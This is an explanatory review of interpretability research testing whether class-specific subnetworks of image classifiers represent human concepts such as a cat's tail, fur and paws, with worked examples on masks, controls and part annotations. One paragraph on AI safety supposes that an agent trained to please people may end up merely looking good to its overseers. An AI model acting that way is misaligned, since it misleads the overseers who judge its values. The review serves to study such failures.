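# Testing whether a neural network's internal parts match human concepts

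## What it would mean for a "cat" subnetwork to contain tail, fur and paws

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a label, such as "cat" or "freight car". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from millions of numbers that an algorithm has adjusted on labelled examples, not from a programmer's description of what a cat looks like. A person who recognises a cat can usually point to its tail, fur or paws, but the classifier returns only the label. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks work internally, would like to find the part of the network responsible for "cat" and show that it uses the same features a person would point to.

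Many things in a collection of photographs predict the label "cat", though, including tails and sofas. A part of the network that gets the label right might depend on either, and its accuracy does not show which.

### From pixels to a label

A photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, usually three for each pixel. These pass through a series of layers, and each layer consists of many units. A unit does one small calculation. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the total if the total is positive and zero if it is not:

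a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The output a is the unit's activation. (Other rules for negative totals exist, but this one is common.) When a is large for an image, researchers say the unit fires on it.

Many image networks are convolutional, meaning that a unit's weights form a small window that slides across the whole image. Such a unit, called a channel or filter, produces a map of activations, one for each position. "Unit" refers to either a single neuron or a whole channel, since we can measure how strongly either one responds to a given image.

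The last layer has one output for each label, and the network chooses the label with the highest output. The weights start out random. During training, an algorithm repeatedly runs labelled images through the network and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that raises the correct label's output. AlexNet, the 2012 network that made this approach famous, sorts images into 1,000 categories using 650,000 neurons and about 60 million weights and other adjustable numbers. Nobody designed any of those neurons to detect a particular thing, so researchers have to examine the trained network to find out whether one responds to tails.

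A subnetwork is a subset of a network's weights or units, kept while the rest are set to zero or otherwise switched off. A mask records which weights to keep, with a one for each weight that stays and a zero for each that is removed. *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) writes the subnetwork as θ ⊙ m, where θ is the list of weights, m is the mask, and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. For example, applying the mask (1, 0, 1) to the weights (0.8, −0.3, 0.5) leaves (0.8, 0, 0.5). In practice, an algorithm searches for a mask with few ones whose subnetwork still performs the task. The mask it finds doesn't show what any of the remaining weights mean.

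*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020), the essay that launched much of this research, describes a circuit as a set of tightly linked features together with the weights between them. Researchers have since used the term more loosely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, calls any subgraph a circuit if its components jointly contribute to some behaviour. The stricter sense is more useful for the cat question. In that sense, a subnetwork becomes a circuit once someone can also explain what its units represent and how they are connected, which is much harder than finding the subnetwork.

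"Concept" also has more than one sense. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, and they allow for concepts that no human language has a word for. Tail, fur and paw are concepts in the narrower sense of categories that people can name and recognise in examples. This section is about the narrower sense, but the wider one matters because a network could have orderly internal categories, none of which match ours.

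### Why people expect to find parts

The expectation goes back to a review of deep learning by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015). In their account, units in the first layer typically respond to edges at particular orientations and places. Units in the second layer detect motifs, which are arrangements of edges. A third layer may combine motifs into parts of familiar objects, and later layers would detect objects as combinations of parts. If this is right, the "cat" output should draw on tail, fur and paw units a few layers earlier, and the cat subnetwork would be close to a weighted list of parts.

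There is some evidence for the idea that a "cat" subnetwork could contain tail, fur and paws. Olah and colleagues, who estimate that they spent thousands of hours studying the neurons of the image classifier InceptionV1, report circuits that assemble a dog head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue, and a car from wheels and windows. These are the closest published findings to the cat example. However, Olah and colleagues present their three general claims under the heading "speculative". Even for the simple curve detector, where seven separate lines of evidence agree, they acknowledge that they cannot rule out a rare second kind of image that also makes the units fire.

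A network could also recognize cats without separate parts for tail, fur and paws. Lepori and colleagues describe a network that matches each new image against stored templates of the whole object. Some values in a cat template would match a tail, but no separate part of the network would represent the tail, so one could not remove it and leave the paws. To distinguish these cases, they look for a subnetwork that performs one subtask and fails at another, then check whether deleting it damages the first subtask more than the second.

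### Why the expectation can fail

Even if the network does have parts of some kind, they may not line up with individual units. InceptionV1 contains a unit that fires on cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues ruled out the possibility that it detects some subtle shape shared by all three. When they generated images to make the unit fire as strongly as possible, they got whiskers and cat eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. Someone who tested the unit only on photographs of animals would have called it a cat unit, but it is polysemantic, meaning that it responds strongly to several unrelated things.

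Polysemantic units seem to be common. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) scored the channels of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, by whether the image patches that most excite each channel fall into distinct groups. They found higher scores in the later of the two stages they examined, toward the end of the network where one would look for tails. The result deserves some caution because one of their checks against chance rotates the data, which preserves all the distances between patches and so can hardly distinguish real groups from accidental ones.

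One concept can also be spread over many units, so that no single unit is "the tail unit". Olah and colleagues found a clean car unit in one layer, but in the next layer the car signal was spread over units that mostly respond to dogs. They named this superposition and suggested that it lets the network use fewer units, since cars and dogs seldom appear together and later layers can tell the two signals apart. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis for large language models, and note that polysemantic units can arise even when there are enough units for each concept to have its own.

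Researchers have tried to undo the mixing. *DUNE* (2026) takes the images that most strongly activate a unit, groups them by which earlier units contributed, and splits the unit into subunits whose activations add up exactly to the original. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes networks trained with most of their weights at zero. Their circuits often contain neurons that correspond to natural concepts, but sparsity reduces the networks' capability, and keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains hard.

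A third kind of failure is unrelated to how the network stores concepts. A unit may cleanly represent a concept that people can name, but that concept may not be part of a cat. ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs on which most of these classifiers train, has a category called "tiger cat", meaning a striped domestic cat, and a separate category for tigers. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) presents a method that alters an image until a classifier becomes more confident in a chosen label. When the label was "tiger cat", the method produced a tiger's face, because some of the training images with that label showed tigers. When the label was "bee", it added flowers.

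Such cues can be strong enough to produce the label without the object. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) describes a test using real photographs that contained a suspect cue but not the object. Classifiers consistently gave these photographs the object's label, and hummingbird, freight car and koala were among the labels misapplied in this way. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) mentions networks that recognise a fish by the fingers of the fisherman holding it up. A "fish" subnetwork extracted from such a classifier would label fish photographs very well, but part of it would be detecting fingers.

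### The same question about human values

A similar but more serious problem arises in AI safety. One proposal for making a powerful model safe is to find the small part of it that represents something like "human values" and build on that part. This might be done by training a second model to select a small set of weights that does well on tasks about values and badly on unrelated ones. But weights that predict what human raters will approve of could also pass that test, and approval is not the same as value. The post *decomposing independent generalizations in neural networks* compares this to a classifier that may recognise cars by their wheels or by their windows. Similarly, an agent trained to make people happy may end up acting on their values or merely looking good to its overseers. Some work, such as *Mapping Moral Reasoning Circuits in Large Language Models*, already searches for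 neurons tied to moral content. Anyone who relies on a part found this way needs a way to check that it represents the intended concept. Cats are a good test case for developing such a check because people agree on what a tail is.

### Four claims in one

The statement "this subnetwork encapsulates cat concepts" combines at least four claims, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

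The weakest sense of containment is *presence*, which means that information about the concept can be read from the component. Researchers usually test for it by training a small extra classifier, called a probe, to predict from the component's activations whether the image contains a tail. If the probe succeeds, the information is there. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the network's output, and they would treat its success only as a source of hypotheses.

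*Selectivity* is the claim that the component responds to the concept and to little else. Polysemantic units fail this test. Units for closely related concepts also fail it, though less obviously. Olah and colleagues give the example of a fur-texture detector and a dog-body detector, which detect different features but whose activations would rise and fall together over most photographs.

*Use* means that the network's output for the label depends on the component through that concept. Only an intervention can show this, such as switching the component off and measuring the change in the "cat" output. Barez and colleagues split the causal question into necessity (does the behaviour suffer without the component?), sufficiency (does the component alone preserve it?) and specificity (are other behaviours spared?). Their specificity concerns effects on the output, so it does not replace selectivity,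 which concerns what the component responds to. None of the three measures alone shows that the output depends on the component through that concept.

*Coverage*, the most demanding requirement, means that the named concepts together account for most of what the subnetwork does. It is easy to confuse with faithfulness, which researchers already measure and which Sharkey and colleagues describe as how closely a circuit approximates the behaviour of the whole network. A subnetwork can reproduce the "cat" label perfectly without containing any concept that people can name.

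### A unit that fires on tails and ropes

An invented example shows how the claims come apart. Take one unit in a cat subnetwork and 1,000 test photographs.

| Photographs | Number | Unit fires on |
|---|---|---|
| Tail visible | 100 | 90 |
| Rope or string, no tail | 100 | 80 |
| Neither | 800 | 16 |

The unit fires on 90% of the photographs with a tail and on about 11% of those without (96 of 900). Its activation alone predicts whether a photograph contains a tail far better than chance, so presence holds. Selectivity fails because fewer than half of the 186 photographs the unit fires on contain a tail.

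If the test set contained only animals, with no rope photographs, the unit would fire on 106 images, 90 of them with tails. It would look like a fairly good tail detector, at 85%, even though the unit itself had not changed. Selectivity is always relative to some set of images, and a set without ropes cannot reveal a response to ropes. Sharkey and colleagues report a real case of this in BERT, a language model, where people who tried to interpret its internal directions arrived at very different meanings depending on which collection of text the examples came from.

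Suppose the subnetwork correctly labels 184 of 200 cat photographs, but only 156 when the supposed tail unit is switched off. The label therefore depends on the unit. But cats play with string, and suppose 120 of the photographs show string and no tail, while only 20 show a tail. If 25 of the 28 lost labels come from the string photographs, the unit contributes to "cat" mostly through string. An experimenter who looked only at the total would instead report that the network uses tails to recognise cats. Varying the tail and the string separately would show how much each contributes.

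For coverage, suppose the subnetwork has 40 units and researchers have named three of them, for tail, fur and paw. With those three switched off, the other 37 still label 140 of the 200 cats correctly. Even if all three names were accurate, most of the subnetwork's ability to recognize cats would remain unexplained.

### Why every test needs a control

All of these numbers need to be compared with those from a control, which is something that should fail the test, such as a random subnetwork of the same size or an untrained network. If the control also passes, passing the test means little.

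This is a practical worry for masks in particular. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, took a large network with random weights, never trained any of them, and searched only for a mask. On ImageNet they found a subnetwork that matched the accuracy of ResNet-34, a trained classifier larger than the subnetwork itself. Their explanation is a matter of counting. Let q be the tiny probability that a given subnetwork of a random network happens to perform well, and S the number of subnetworks. The probability that none performs well is then roughly (1 − q)^S. A network with n weights has 2ⁿ possible masks, so 50 weights already allow about 10¹⁵ of them, and with q at one in a million million the chance of finding nothing is effectively zero. (The formula treats subnetworks as independent, which overlapping ones are not, so it is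 an intuition more than a proof.)

A search over masks can therefore build a cat detector out of weights that had nothing to do with cats, so a mask that labels cats well does not show that training created a cat subnetwork. Researchers can check for this by running the same search on an untrained copy of the network and comparing the results. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) made this comparison for masks that kept 5% of the weights, and found that the masks performed substantially better on trained networks. Barez and colleagues ask for a similar comparison in tests of necessity and sufficiency, against equally large random sets of components.

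Tests of single units also need to account for chance matches. If one unit in a hundred would pass a test for "tail" by luck, about five units in a layer of 500 will pass even if none of them detects tails. A researcher who reports only the best match will then appear to have found a tail detector.

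## Subnetworks extracted for a single label

One way to look for a cat subnetwork is to take a trained classifier, delete whatever the "cat" output doesn't need, and examine what remains. Several groups have tried this since 2019, some for every category in ImageNet. The remaining part usually still gives the label, but none of the groups directly tested whether it represents tails and paws.

### Learning a mask for one class

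The experimenter starts with a trained network, keeps its weights fixed, and attaches a gate to each weight or channel. Each gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight or the channel's output. With every gate at 1, the network behaves as before. An algorithm then runs photographs through the gated network and adjusts the gates, much as training adjusts weights. The goal is to preserve the output for the chosen class while moving as many gates as possible toward 0. Finally, the experimenter rounds each gate to 0 or 1 to get the mask.

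The search needs some pressure to close gates, because the whole network already reproduces its own output perfectly. Lepori and colleagues also wanted a small subnetwork because they planned to delete it afterwards, and deleting a large one would damage everything else the network does.

Wang, Hu and Su (2019), in *Interpretable Disentanglement of Neural Networks by Extracting Class-Specific Subnetwork*, put gates on the output channels of several layers in AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50, three standard ImageNet classifiers. For each class they minimised

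average over images of BCE(p, q) + γ × (sum of the gates)

Here p is the full network's probability for the class, q is the gated network's probability, and γ sets the price of an open gate. BCE stands for binary cross-entropy:

BCE(p, q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

For a given p, the BCE is smallest when q equals p. If the full network gives "cat" a probability of 90%, the BCE is 0.33 for a subnetwork that also gives 90% and 0.69 for one that gives 50%. A channel's gate therefore stays open only if closing it would increase the BCE by more than it reduces the penalty.

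The subnetwork is meant to reproduce the full network's output, not the true label. If the full network labels some sofas "cat", the subnetwork should too. This is the right target for anyone who wants to understand the network, but it means the subnetwork inherits the network's shortcuts. Wang and colleagues balanced the photographs by using all the training images of the class and an equal number from other classes. A subnetwork that answered "cat" to everything would therefore do badly on half of them.

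Wang and colleagues then checked whether the subnetworks helped to locate the object. They ran six saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most influence an output, on both the full networks and the subnetworks. A standard benchmark measured how often the highlighted region failed to match the object's position. On AlexNet and VGG16, this error fell for all six methods, by between 0.3 and 5.8 percentage points. On ResNet-50, it fell for four methods, in one case from 49.2% to 41.6%, but rose from 47.3% to 50.3% for Deconv and from 42.6% to 45.1% for GradCAM, which had been the most accurate of the six on the full network.

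So the subnetworks often locate the object better. This is some evidence that they don't rely only on background, but it is weak evidence about concepts, because a method can locate a whole cat without separating its tail from its fur. It would also help to know how a random selection of channels scores, since removing any set of channels might sharpen the highlights.

### Why a constant "cat" answer can score 100%

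The example closest to ours comes from Hu, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Architecture Disentanglement for Deep Neural Networks*, who illustrate their method with a network split into a "panda" subnetwork and a "tabby" subnetwork. They too learn a gate for each channel. For a channel with activation r and gate m, their objective includes

β(mr)² + (r − mr)²

The left-hand term rewards closing the gate, and the right-hand term rewards leaving the channel's output unchanged. On their own, the two terms balance at m = 1/(1 + β) for every active channel, whatever it detects. Only the rest of the objective, which rewards a confident answer for the chosen class, can distinguish a useful channel from a useless one. Hu and colleagues compute that part only on photographs of the chosen class, so the objective does not penalise a set of channels that produces "tabby" for every photograph.

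They tested the subnetworks in the same way, giving each one only images of its own class. Average accuracy on ImageNet rose from 71.6% for the full VGG16 to 99.9% for its subnetworks, and from 76.1% to 99.9% for ResNet-50. Deleting parts of a network can make it almost perfect on this test because the experimenter uses each photograph's true label to choose the subnetwork, so the choice already supplies the correct answer.

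Suppose we have 100 photographs of cats and 900 of other things. One subnetwork always answers "cat". Another finds 90 of the cats and mislabels 45 of the other photographs.

| Measure | Always answers "cat" | Real detector |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on cat photographs only | 100% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy (average of the success rates on cats and on other things) | 50% | 92.5% |
| Precision (share of "cat" answers that are right) | 10% | 67% |

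The useless subnetwork scores higher than the good one on recall, which is accuracy on cat photographs alone. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the subnetworks can output their target classes whatever images they receive, so the rise to 99.9% is not evidence that a subnetwork recognises anything.

Their collage test is more informative. They joined four photographs with randomly chosen labels into one picture. For example, they combined a goldfish, a damselfish, a mobile phone and a chain-link fence, and gave the picture to the goldfish subnetwork. In each layer, they took the most active positions and measured the share that fell on the goldfish quarter. They repeated this 1,000 times with different classes. A subnetwork that responded equally to everything would score about 25%.

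In VGG16 the hit rate began to rise at the eighth of 13 layers and peaked in the last two. In ResNet-50 it peaked in the second-to-last layer. DenseNet121, where every layer passes its output to many later ones, had low hit rates in all layers. The rising hit rates suggest that at least some subnetworks favour their own class, since a constant answer would not explain the rise. But the goldfish quarter also contains the goldfish's surroundings, so a response to aquarium water would count as a hit.

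### Counting false alarms

Andrade and Konkle (2025), in *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, extracted a subnetwork for each of AlexNet's 1,000 categories. They extended earlier work on pruning a network while preserving a single feature, and scored weights instead of learning gates. To estimate how much each weight contributes to a category's output, they multiplied the signal passing through the weight by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with that signal. They averaged this score over a few photographs and found that four per category were enough for a stable ranking. They then set the lowest-ranked weights to zero first, working through the fully connected layers and then the convolutional ones, until accuracy fell below a threshold.

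Their accuracy measure is harder to inflate. They replaced the full network's "cat" output with the subnetwork's, which then had to exceed the other 999 outputs for a photograph to be labelled "cat". They subtracted the share of other photographs labelled "cat" from the share of cat photographs labelled "cat". An output that was always the highest would score 0, because both shares would be 100%.

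On new photographs, the subnetworks averaged 47.5% by this measure, which is 90.9% of the full network's 52.3%. Sparsity averaged 45.3%, meaning a little over half of the weights remained. It varied a lot between categories (standard deviation 16.2 percentage points).

The corrected score is much better evidence than the 99.9% figure, but it is lenient when cats are rare. The test used 30 photographs per category, so only 30 of the 30,000 images were of cats. A subnetwork that identified 16 of them and mislabeled 5% of the other images as cats would score about 48%, even though only about 1% of the images it labeled "cat" would be cats. Nothing suggests that Andrade and Konkle's subnetworks are this bad, but the corrected score can't rule it out.

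In *Routing the Lottery*, Stefański, Presta and Byra (2026) made subnetworks part of training from the start, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. For each class, they trained a copy of the same random network to tell that class from the others, removed its smallest weights, reset the rest to their starting values and repeated the process. This gave ten masks, each selecting one class's subnetwork from a shared set of weights. They then trained the subnetworks together.

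The subnetworks had recall between 0.81 and 0.82, but precision of only 0.26 to 0.28. With recall of 0.82 and precision of 0.28, a "cat" subnetwork would correctly label 82 of 100 cat images, but would also label about 210 images of other things as cats. Stefański and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in favour of sensitivity, and suggest that a stricter threshold could recover some precision. Low precision may be acceptable for their purpose, which is a smaller and more accurate network, but it is a problem for ours. Most of the images that the subnetwork labels as cats would show something else, so a feature that it responds to need not be a feature of cats.

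Another option is to train a sparse subnetwork to classify a chosen set of classes accurately and remain uncertain on all others, as Caso, Fonio and colleagues (2026) did in *Composable Sparse Subnetworks via Maximum-Entropy Principle*. A subnetwork that always gave the same answer would fail this objective. They report high accuracy on the chosen classes with little leakage to the rest. When they added the weights of several such networks, or averaged their outputs, the combination often recovered the performance of a general classifier. Because their method changes the weights, it shows that one can build fairly separate class modules, but not that an existing classifier already contains them.

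### Similar classes, similar masks

Once every class has a mask, researchers can compare the masks. If the subnetworks for cat and dog share many weights and those for cat and truck share few, the masks may reflect features like fur and paws.

Stefański and colleagues tested this with WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by kind, so that "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "truck". They measured the overlap of two masks by intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of weights that both masks keep divided by the number that at least one keeps. They compared the ranking of classes by mask overlap with the ranking by WordNet distance, where a correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was 0.6 to 0.7 for cat and deer, but only 0.2 to 0.3 for airplane and truck.

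The subnetworks also overlapped less in deeper layers. The average overlap was about 0.86 in shallow layers, presumably because recognizing any class requires detecting edges and textures. In deep layers it was about 0.31, with 0.33 to 0.36 for related animals and 0.27 to 0.31 for unrelated pairs.

These differences are small, and some overlap would occur by chance. If two random masks each keep a share k of the weights, the expected IoU is about

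k² / (2k − k²) = k / (2 − k)

This is 0.33 for masks that keep half the weights, about the same as the deep-layer figures, and 0.38 for masks the size of Andrade and Konkle's average subnetwork. The raw overlap is therefore hard to interpret without the sparsity, and the differences between pairs are more informative. The correlations are also based on little data, since each CIFAR-10 class can be compared with only nine others.

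Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't show which concepts the network has learned. One network might recognise animals by fur, paws and ears, and another by their surroundings, using furniture for cats and dogs and grass for deer and horses. In both networks, the cat mask would resemble the dog mask and the deer mask would resemble the horse mask, because related animals tend to have similar bodies and people tend to photograph them in similar places. WordNet distance doesn't directly measure similarity in bodies or surroundings, but it can correlate with both.

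Some of the published examples look more like the second network. Wang and colleagues grouped their 1,000 subnetworks by similarity. Many groups were sensible, such as French loaf, cheeseburger and hot dog, but one contained airliner, lighthouse and boathouse. Hu and colleagues list the three ResNet-50 subnetworks most similar to the one for military plane: airliner, crane and mosque. Perhaps these subnetworks share units for sky or for long straight edges. The masks can't confirm either explanation, because they record which weights two classes share but not what those weights respond to.

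Mask similarity seems related to the network's behaviour. When VGG16 misclassified an ImageNet photograph, the mask for the wrong label overlapped with the mask for the right one by 78.6% on average, compared with 73.7% for other labels. Hu and colleagues take this as a partial explanation of why networks make mistakes. The result is consistent with either account of what the masks contain, since two classes might be easy to confuse because they share body parts or a background.

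### Could the search have built the detector?

All of this assumes that the search finds something already in the network. Masks of random networks give the strongest reason to doubt this assumption.

*Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) reports that an untrained network can reach 80% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a mask alone, where guessing gives 10%. Ramanujan and colleagues found their ImageNet subnetwork by giving each random weight a score, keeping the 30% of weights with the highest scores in each layer, and adjusting only the scores. The subnetwork reached 73.3% accuracy, even though all the weights in a layer had the same size and only their signs were random.

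Deleting weights can have the same effect as training. For example, a good detector might need a connection of strength 0.37, and the random network might have ten connections that could stand in for it, each with a random strength. Ten connections have 1,024 subsets, and there is a good chance that the strengths in one of them add up to almost exactly 0.37. Deleting the connections outside that subset leaves the detector with the equivalent of the connection it needs.

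Several proofs generalize this idea. According to the summary in *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026), pruning a random network can approximate any target network with ReLU activations, max(0, x), if the random network is twice as deep as the target and wider by a factor that grows logarithmically with the target's size. *Double-Scoring* (2026) treats the existence of such subnetworks as settled and presents a search that finds them reliably with about as much computation as ordinary training.

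The argument is weaker for masks that remove whole units. In *Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning*, Ferré, Giroire and colleagues (2026) studied how large a random layer must be before pruning can make it imitate a single target neuron to within an error ε. The required size grows with log(1/ε) if pruning can delete individual weights, but at least in proportion to 1/ε if it can delete only whole neurons. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.001 therefore multiplies the size by about 3 for weights and by at least 100 for neurons. The proof concerns a simple two-layer network, so it doesn't carry over directly to the channel masks of Wang or Hu, but it suggests that a channel mask is much less able than a weight mask to create a new detector.

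Masks can give new abilities to trained networks as well as random ones. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) cites earlier work in which learning a mask was enough to make an ImageNet classifier perform new tasks. So the success of a "cat" mask does not show that the network had a separate cat subnetwork before the mask was learned.

### Controls for the mask search

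Cao and colleagues propose a way to limit this problem. They want to know whether the language model BERT already represents grammatical properties of a sentence. The usual method is to train a probe on BERT's activations, but a powerful probe may learn the task by itself. They search for a subnetwork of BERT instead, minimising

average task error + λ × (expected share of gates that are open)

and train only a simple output layer on top. During the search each gate is random, with a probability of being open that the algorithm can adjust, so the search can change the number of open gates smoothly even though the final mask contains only zeros and ones. The method is still in use: *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) gives essentially the same objective.

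Cao and colleagues repeated the search on randomised copies of BERT. In one copy, they randomised the main layers but kept the vectors that represent individual words. In another, they randomised both.

| Task (score in %) | Trained BERT | Main layers random | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging (noun, verb and so on) | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Dependency parsing (which word depends on which) | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
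| Named entity recognition (people, places and so on) | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |

For parsing, training made a large difference, so the subnetwork must depend on something BERT learned. For part-of-speech tagging, the score was 93.4%, but it was still 87.5% with random main layers, so most of that success comes from the word vectors and the search. A "cat" subnetwork should likewise be judged only by how much it improves on the score from an untrained copy.

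Cao and colleagues claim that their method is also less able than an ordinary probe to learn a task by itself, but the evidence is mixed. When all the weights were random, the subnetworks scored far lower than the probe on named entities (30.8% against 53.3%) but slightly higher on part-of-speech tagging. When only the main layers were random, the two methods scored within about a point of each other on all three tasks.

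The other control is to limit how much information the mask can hold. A mask needs one bit per entry. BERT has 72 large weight matrices, so a mask that can only keep or remove whole matrices has 72 bits, and even this gave high accuracy for part-of-speech tagging and parsing. The ordinary probe's accuracy fell sharply at around 20,000 bits. A 72-bit mask has little room to encode a new skill, although the count excludes the output layer that both methods train.

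The same count is useful for image classifiers. A mask over all the channels in VGG16's convolutional layers has 4,224 bits, whereas a mask over AlexNet's weights has about 60 million. By this count, Andrade and Konkle's subnetworks carry the greatest risk of being detectors built by accident, but the risk is reduced because they didn't search freely over the 60 million bits. They took their scores from the trained network's gradients, and for each category they tuned only how far to prune and a single constant added to the output. Running the method on an untrained AlexNet would still be an easy check, but they report no such run.

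The location of a subnetwork can also serve as a control. In the trained BERT, the subnetworks were concentrated in particular layers, with the one for part-of-speech tagging earliest and the one for named entities latest. In the copy with random main layers, they were spread evenly. If a cat subnetwork were equally spread out in trained and untrained classifiers, that would be a reason to doubt the search method.

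### Subnetworks found without naming a class

A search for the cat subnetwork will return one whether or not the network is organised by class. Parameter decomposition, a newer line of work, splits all of a network's weights into parts without first choosing a label or assuming what each part does.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) splits a network's weights into parts under three requirements. The parts must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be necessary for any input, and each should be simple. The basic part is a rank-one matrix, which responds to one pattern in a layer's input and writes one pattern to its output. Unlike a mask, this allows two parts to share a weight, each contributing some of its value. A small auxiliary network predicts how necessary each part is for each input, on a scale from 0 to 1. The algorithm then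 shrinks the unnecessary parts by random amounts and trains the parts and the auxiliary network together to keep the output unchanged. The method recovered the mechanisms of small artificial networks whose workings were already known.

Random shrinking helps answer the objection that a mask search can build a detector. An ordinary mask search checks the output only with every rejected weight switched off. If two rejected parts have opposite effects that cancel out, removing both leaves the output unchanged, even though the network depends on each of them and removing just one would change the answer. Parameter decomposition requires the output to be preserved when any combination of the unnecessary parts is removed. A detector that exists only because the search deleted the right weights should fail this test, because restoring some of them would break it.

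In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) made the requirement stricter by searching for the most damaging combinations instead of relying on random ones. They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and obtained about 10,000 active parts, of which the model needed 205 on average at each position in a text. Many of the parts responded to coherent categories of input.

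The decomposition is far from exact. With random removals, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 27% of its training. With only the necessary parts switched on, it did about as well as the original had after 8% to 12%. The decomposition also withstood about 20 steps of the search for damaging combinations but collapsed by 160. The paper argues that complete robustness to the search would not necessarily be desirable, so it isn't obvious how much of this is a failure. Still, the support for a claim that certain parts are unnecessary depends on how hard someone has looked for a counterexample.

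The evidence is thinner for image classifiers. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) tried a related method on one block of MobileNetV3-small, a compact image classifier. They looked for directions of weight change that would strongly affect the output for some photographs and barely affect it for others. They asked for 100 such directions, and about 40% were unused. The rest reproduced the quantities being decomposed with an error of 23%.

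Chrisman and colleagues interpreted each direction by looking at the photographs it affected most. Some directions seemed to correspond to the faces of certain animals, others to colours, objects or backgrounds. Many were hard to interpret, more so than the directions found in a small language model, where the same method had a larger error. The researchers suspect that some of the unclear directions pick out particular shapes, which someone looking at whole photographs would easily miss.

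## Comparing internal units with annotated object parts

Experimenters can test whether a unit responds to tails or paws by using images in which people have already outlined these parts. They run the images through the network, mark the region where the unit is active, and measure how closely that region matches each outline. This test is more direct than looking at the photographs that affect the unit, which leaves a lot to the viewer's judgement.

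### Scoring a match

The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), which Stefański and colleagues used to compare masks. It is the number of pixels that two regions share, divided by the number that at least one of them covers.

Suppose a tail covers 400 pixels, a unit's active region covers 500, and the two overlap on 200. Together they cover 400 + 500 − 200 = 700 pixels, so the IoU is 200/700, or about 0.29. The unit covers half of the tail, and 40% of its active region lies on the tail. The IoU is lower than both figures because its denominator includes both the tail pixels the unit missed and the active pixels outside the tail.

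IoU describes a single match. To score a detector over many photographs, researchers often use average precision (AP). They sort all the detections from the strongest activation to the weakest and go down the list. Each time they reach a real tail, they note what share of the detections so far were correct. AP is the average of these shares over all the tails in the photographs, with a zero for each tail that the detector missed. If there are four tails, and the detections in order are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, the shares are 1, 1 and 3/4, and the missed tail adds 0. The AP is 2.75/4, or 69%. (Benchmarks differ slightly in how they smooth this calculation.)

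### Looking for cat parts in AlexNet

In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) ran this test on 105 parts of 16 kinds of object, including cats. The part outlines came from PASCAL-Part, a collection of annotated photographs. The network was a version of AlexNet further trained to detect objects.

They treated every peak in a filter's activation map as a detection. But a filter in the fifth and last convolutional layer receives input from a square covering most of the object, which is far too large to match a part such as a tail. So for each pair of filter and part, they trained a small linear model, called a box regressor, to shift and resize the square to fit the part. A detection counted as correct if the resulting box had an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.4 with a box around the real part.

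Since one filter may recognise only some tails, they also searched for combinations of filters. Each candidate was a mask over the layer's 256 filters. A genetic algorithm started with 200 candidates and, over 100 generations, recombined and altered those with the highest AP.

The regressor raised the average AP over all parts from 6.1% to 19.0% for the best single filters, and combining filters raised it to 24.2%. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues counted a part as having emerged if its AP exceeded 30%, and 34 of the 105 parts did. When they ignored false alarms and required only that a combination find at least half of a part's instances, the number rose to 71. Many parts therefore have filters that respond to them, but many of those filters also respond to other things.

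The cat results are discouraging for anyone hoping to find a tail unit:

| Cat part | Best filter, layer 1 (AP, %) | Best filter, layer 5 (AP, %) | Best combination, layer 5 (AP, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 16.8 | 53.9 | 59.1 |
| Ear | 1.9 | 17.5 | 20.3 |
| Tail | 1.0 | 2.2 | 6.1 |
| Eye | 0.6 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| Paw | 0.6 | 1.5 | 3.4 |

Only the head passes 30%. The published table has no row for cat legs, but horse legs reach 33.0%.

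The test conditions also made it easier for filters to score well. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues used images from the network's own training set. They showed the network only a tight crop around each object, so a tail filter that also responded to ropes elsewhere in the photograph would not have scored lower.

### Why the head emerges and the tail does not

Larger parts tended to have higher AP, with a correlation of 0.7 between a part's AP and its size relative to the object. Some of this correlation comes from the scoring, because the same position error lowers IoU more for a small part than for a large one. If a box of 100 by 100 pixels is off by 5 pixels in both directions, its IoU with the true box is still 0.82. For a box of 10 by 10 pixels, the same error gives an IoU of 0.14.

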